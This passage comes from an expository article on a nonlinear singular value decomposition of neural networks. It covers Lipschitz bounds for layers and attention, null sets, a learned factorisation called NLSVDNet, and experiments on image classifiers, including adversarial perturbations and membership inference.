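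The upper bound in the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem carries over. With the values in decreasing order, the error of UΣ_kv(x) is at most σ_(k+1)‖x‖, because v preserves length. The lower bound does not carry over, because its proof for a matrix uses a unit input in the span of v_1, …, v_(k+1), and the image of a nonlinear lift is a curved set that may contain no suitable point.

### Networks with biases, normalisation and attention

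A network with biases usually has f(0) ≠ 0. Brown and colleagues therefore choose a reference input x* and decompose the change in output, f_*(h) = f(x* + h) − f(x*), which is zero at h = 0. If f has a finite Lipschitz constant L, then ‖f_*(h)‖ ≤ L‖h‖, so the theorem applies.

The values in an NLSVD describe the network relative to one reference input, and changing the reference can change them. For f(t) = max(0, t + 1) on the interval from −3 to 3, the largest gain of f_* is 1 with the reference 0, but 0.8 with the reference −2.

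A network has a finite Lipschitz constant if each of its layers does, because the constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, and the constant of a composition is at most their product. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) uses these two rules to bound whole language models. Matrices, convolutions, pooling and ReLUs all have finite constants. So does layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, provided that it adds a small number ε > 0 to the variance before dividing by the square root.

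Attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens in a language model, needs the extra condition that its inputs are bounded. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The constant is finite on a compact set, such as all token vectors up to a given length, and *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that it grows at most like √n for n tokens.

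These bounds let Brown and colleagues apply their theorem to fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, and to transformers with bounded inputs and a maximum text length. The theorem also covers the denoising networks in image generators, once the time step and any conditioning are fixed. It does not cover transformers that accept text of unlimited length.

These bounds help prove that an NLSVD exists, but they are much less useful for choosing its values. Brown and colleagues bound the constant of layer normalisation by 2/√ε times its largest learned scale. With ε = 0.00001 and a scale of 1, this bound is 632, and ten such layers in sequence give a bound of about 10²⁸.

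### Null sets and a left inverse

The singular values in the NLSVD are not very informative, but the decomposition describes simply which inputs share an output. If all σ_i are positive, f(x) = f(y) exactly when v(x) and v(y) agree in their first m entries, that is, when v(x) − v(y) lies in the null space of Σ. This null space is a linear subspace and is the same for every input.

In the two-neuron layer, the sets of inputs that share an output were points, half-lines and a whole sector. Each set consists of the inputs that v maps into one shifted copy of the same null space in the larger space. The sets have different shapes because the image of v fills only part of the larger space and meets each copy differently.

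We can also recover an input from its lift by taking the last n entries and rescaling them to have the same norm as the whole vector. For (0.3, 0, 0.572, −0.763), this gives (0.6, −0.8) again. To look for inputs with a chosen output y, Brown and colleagues divide the entries of y by the σ_i, add a vector from the null space of Σ, and apply this left inverse of the lift.

This works only if the resulting vector is in the image of v. Suppose we want the output (0.6, 0) and add (0, 0, 0, −1) to (0.3, 0, 0, 0). The sum has length 1.044, and the left inverse maps it to (0, −1.044), whose output is (0, 0) instead of (0.6, 0).

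### Training the factorisation into a network

Brown and colleagues also train networks of the form f(x) = Kg(x), called NLSVDNets, where K is the last linear layer and g contains everything before it. To make g preserve length, they take an ordinary network g_0 and rescale its output:

g(x) = ‖x‖ g_0(x)/‖g_0(x)‖.

A second network learns to recover x from g(x), which encourages g to be injective but doesn't guarantee it. If K = UΣVᵀ is the SVD of the last layer, then v(x) = Vᵀg(x) is the lift. Unlike the direct construction, this one allows U to be any orthogonal matrix.

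In an ordinary autoencoder, the size of a code has no fixed meaning, because we can double every code and halve the decoder's inputs to match. Rescaling removes this ambiguity, but several networks of the form Kg can still compute the same f. Brown and colleagues give an example with one input, where K is diag(10, 1) followed by a column of zeros, and their direct construction returns 14.91 and 0.745 instead of 10 and 1.

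On CIFAR-10, the trained networks can't meet the theorem's conditions on the whole input space. They encode each image's 3,072 numbers as 1,000, and Brown and colleagues prove that no continuous injective map can reduce the dimension of an open set of inputs. Natural images may lie near a lower-dimensional surface, but the decoder recovered only their main colours and rough layout. When Brown and colleagues decoded null-space variations of a class's code, the network assigned the results to the intended class between 0% and 64% of the time.

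### Experiments on image classifiers

Brown and colleagues tested whether the singular values of K can be recovered when the network is treated as a black box. They trained NLSVDNets on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing, then compared the largest gains they could find with the singular values. With 1,000 held-out images, they recovered 64% of the values on average for both data sets. Using gradient ascent to search for inputs with larger gains raised this to 97.1% for MNIST and 95.8% for Fashion-MNIST.

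So some inputs come close to the gains that K allows, but the largest gain in a sample of ordinary images can be a third lower. Values estimated from such a sample may be too small for the construction, because a(x)² can then be negative at other inputs. We can detect this by checking the sign of a(x)², but only at the inputs we test. The search also doesn't show that f determines K, since the comparison uses networks whose K is already known.

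The direct construction reproduced the networks' outputs with a mean squared error of about 5×10⁻¹⁴. Because v(x) contains f(x), this result only checks the arithmetic and doesn't test whether the construction can predict the outputs.

The radial error, which measures how far a code's length is from its input's length, was about 4×10⁻⁸ for an NLSVDNet and about 0.6 for a matched autoencoder. The NLSVDNet's error is just rounding error, because the network rescales every code to the length of its input. Ordinary training doesn't preserve length by itself, as the autoencoder's error shows. Radial error doesn't measure whether a network preserves the distance between two inputs.

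Brown and colleagues also used the NLSVD to find small changes to an image that make a classifier change its answer. On CIFAR-10, their search succeeded for all 100 test images with an average change of length 0.22, while an established attack by Carlini and Wagner succeeded for 87% with an average change of 13.70. On MNIST, their changes were longer than those of the Carlini and Wagner attack, at 18.30 against 13.47. But in the direct construction, σ_iv_i(x) is the score of one class, so the search follows the gradient of the difference between two class scores, which anyone can estimate without the factorisation.

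The SVD of K was more informative about unbalanced training data. Brown and colleagues kept all the examples of one class and as little as 0.5% of the others. The leading singular direction then carried about 95% of the part of that class's codes that K doesn't map to zero, compared with 9% to 16% when the data were nearly balanced. The smallest singular value also fell, from 1.29 to 0.50 on MNIST. These measurements describe a linear last layer, which most classifiers have. They are easier to interpret when the codes have a fixed length, because longer codes then can't compensate for a small singular value.

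The same singular values had no visible effect on privacy. The test measured how well an attacker could tell which images a CIFAR-10 network was trained on, with a score of 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The NLSVDNet scored 0.635 and an ordinary convolutional network 0.696. Training penalised singular values of K above a threshold, and the score stayed between 0.640 and 0.644 as that threshold varied from 1 to 64. The same architecture trained only to classify, without the penalty or the reconstruction task, scored 0.736, so the NLSVDNet's lower score seems to come from the training objective rather than from the form Kg.
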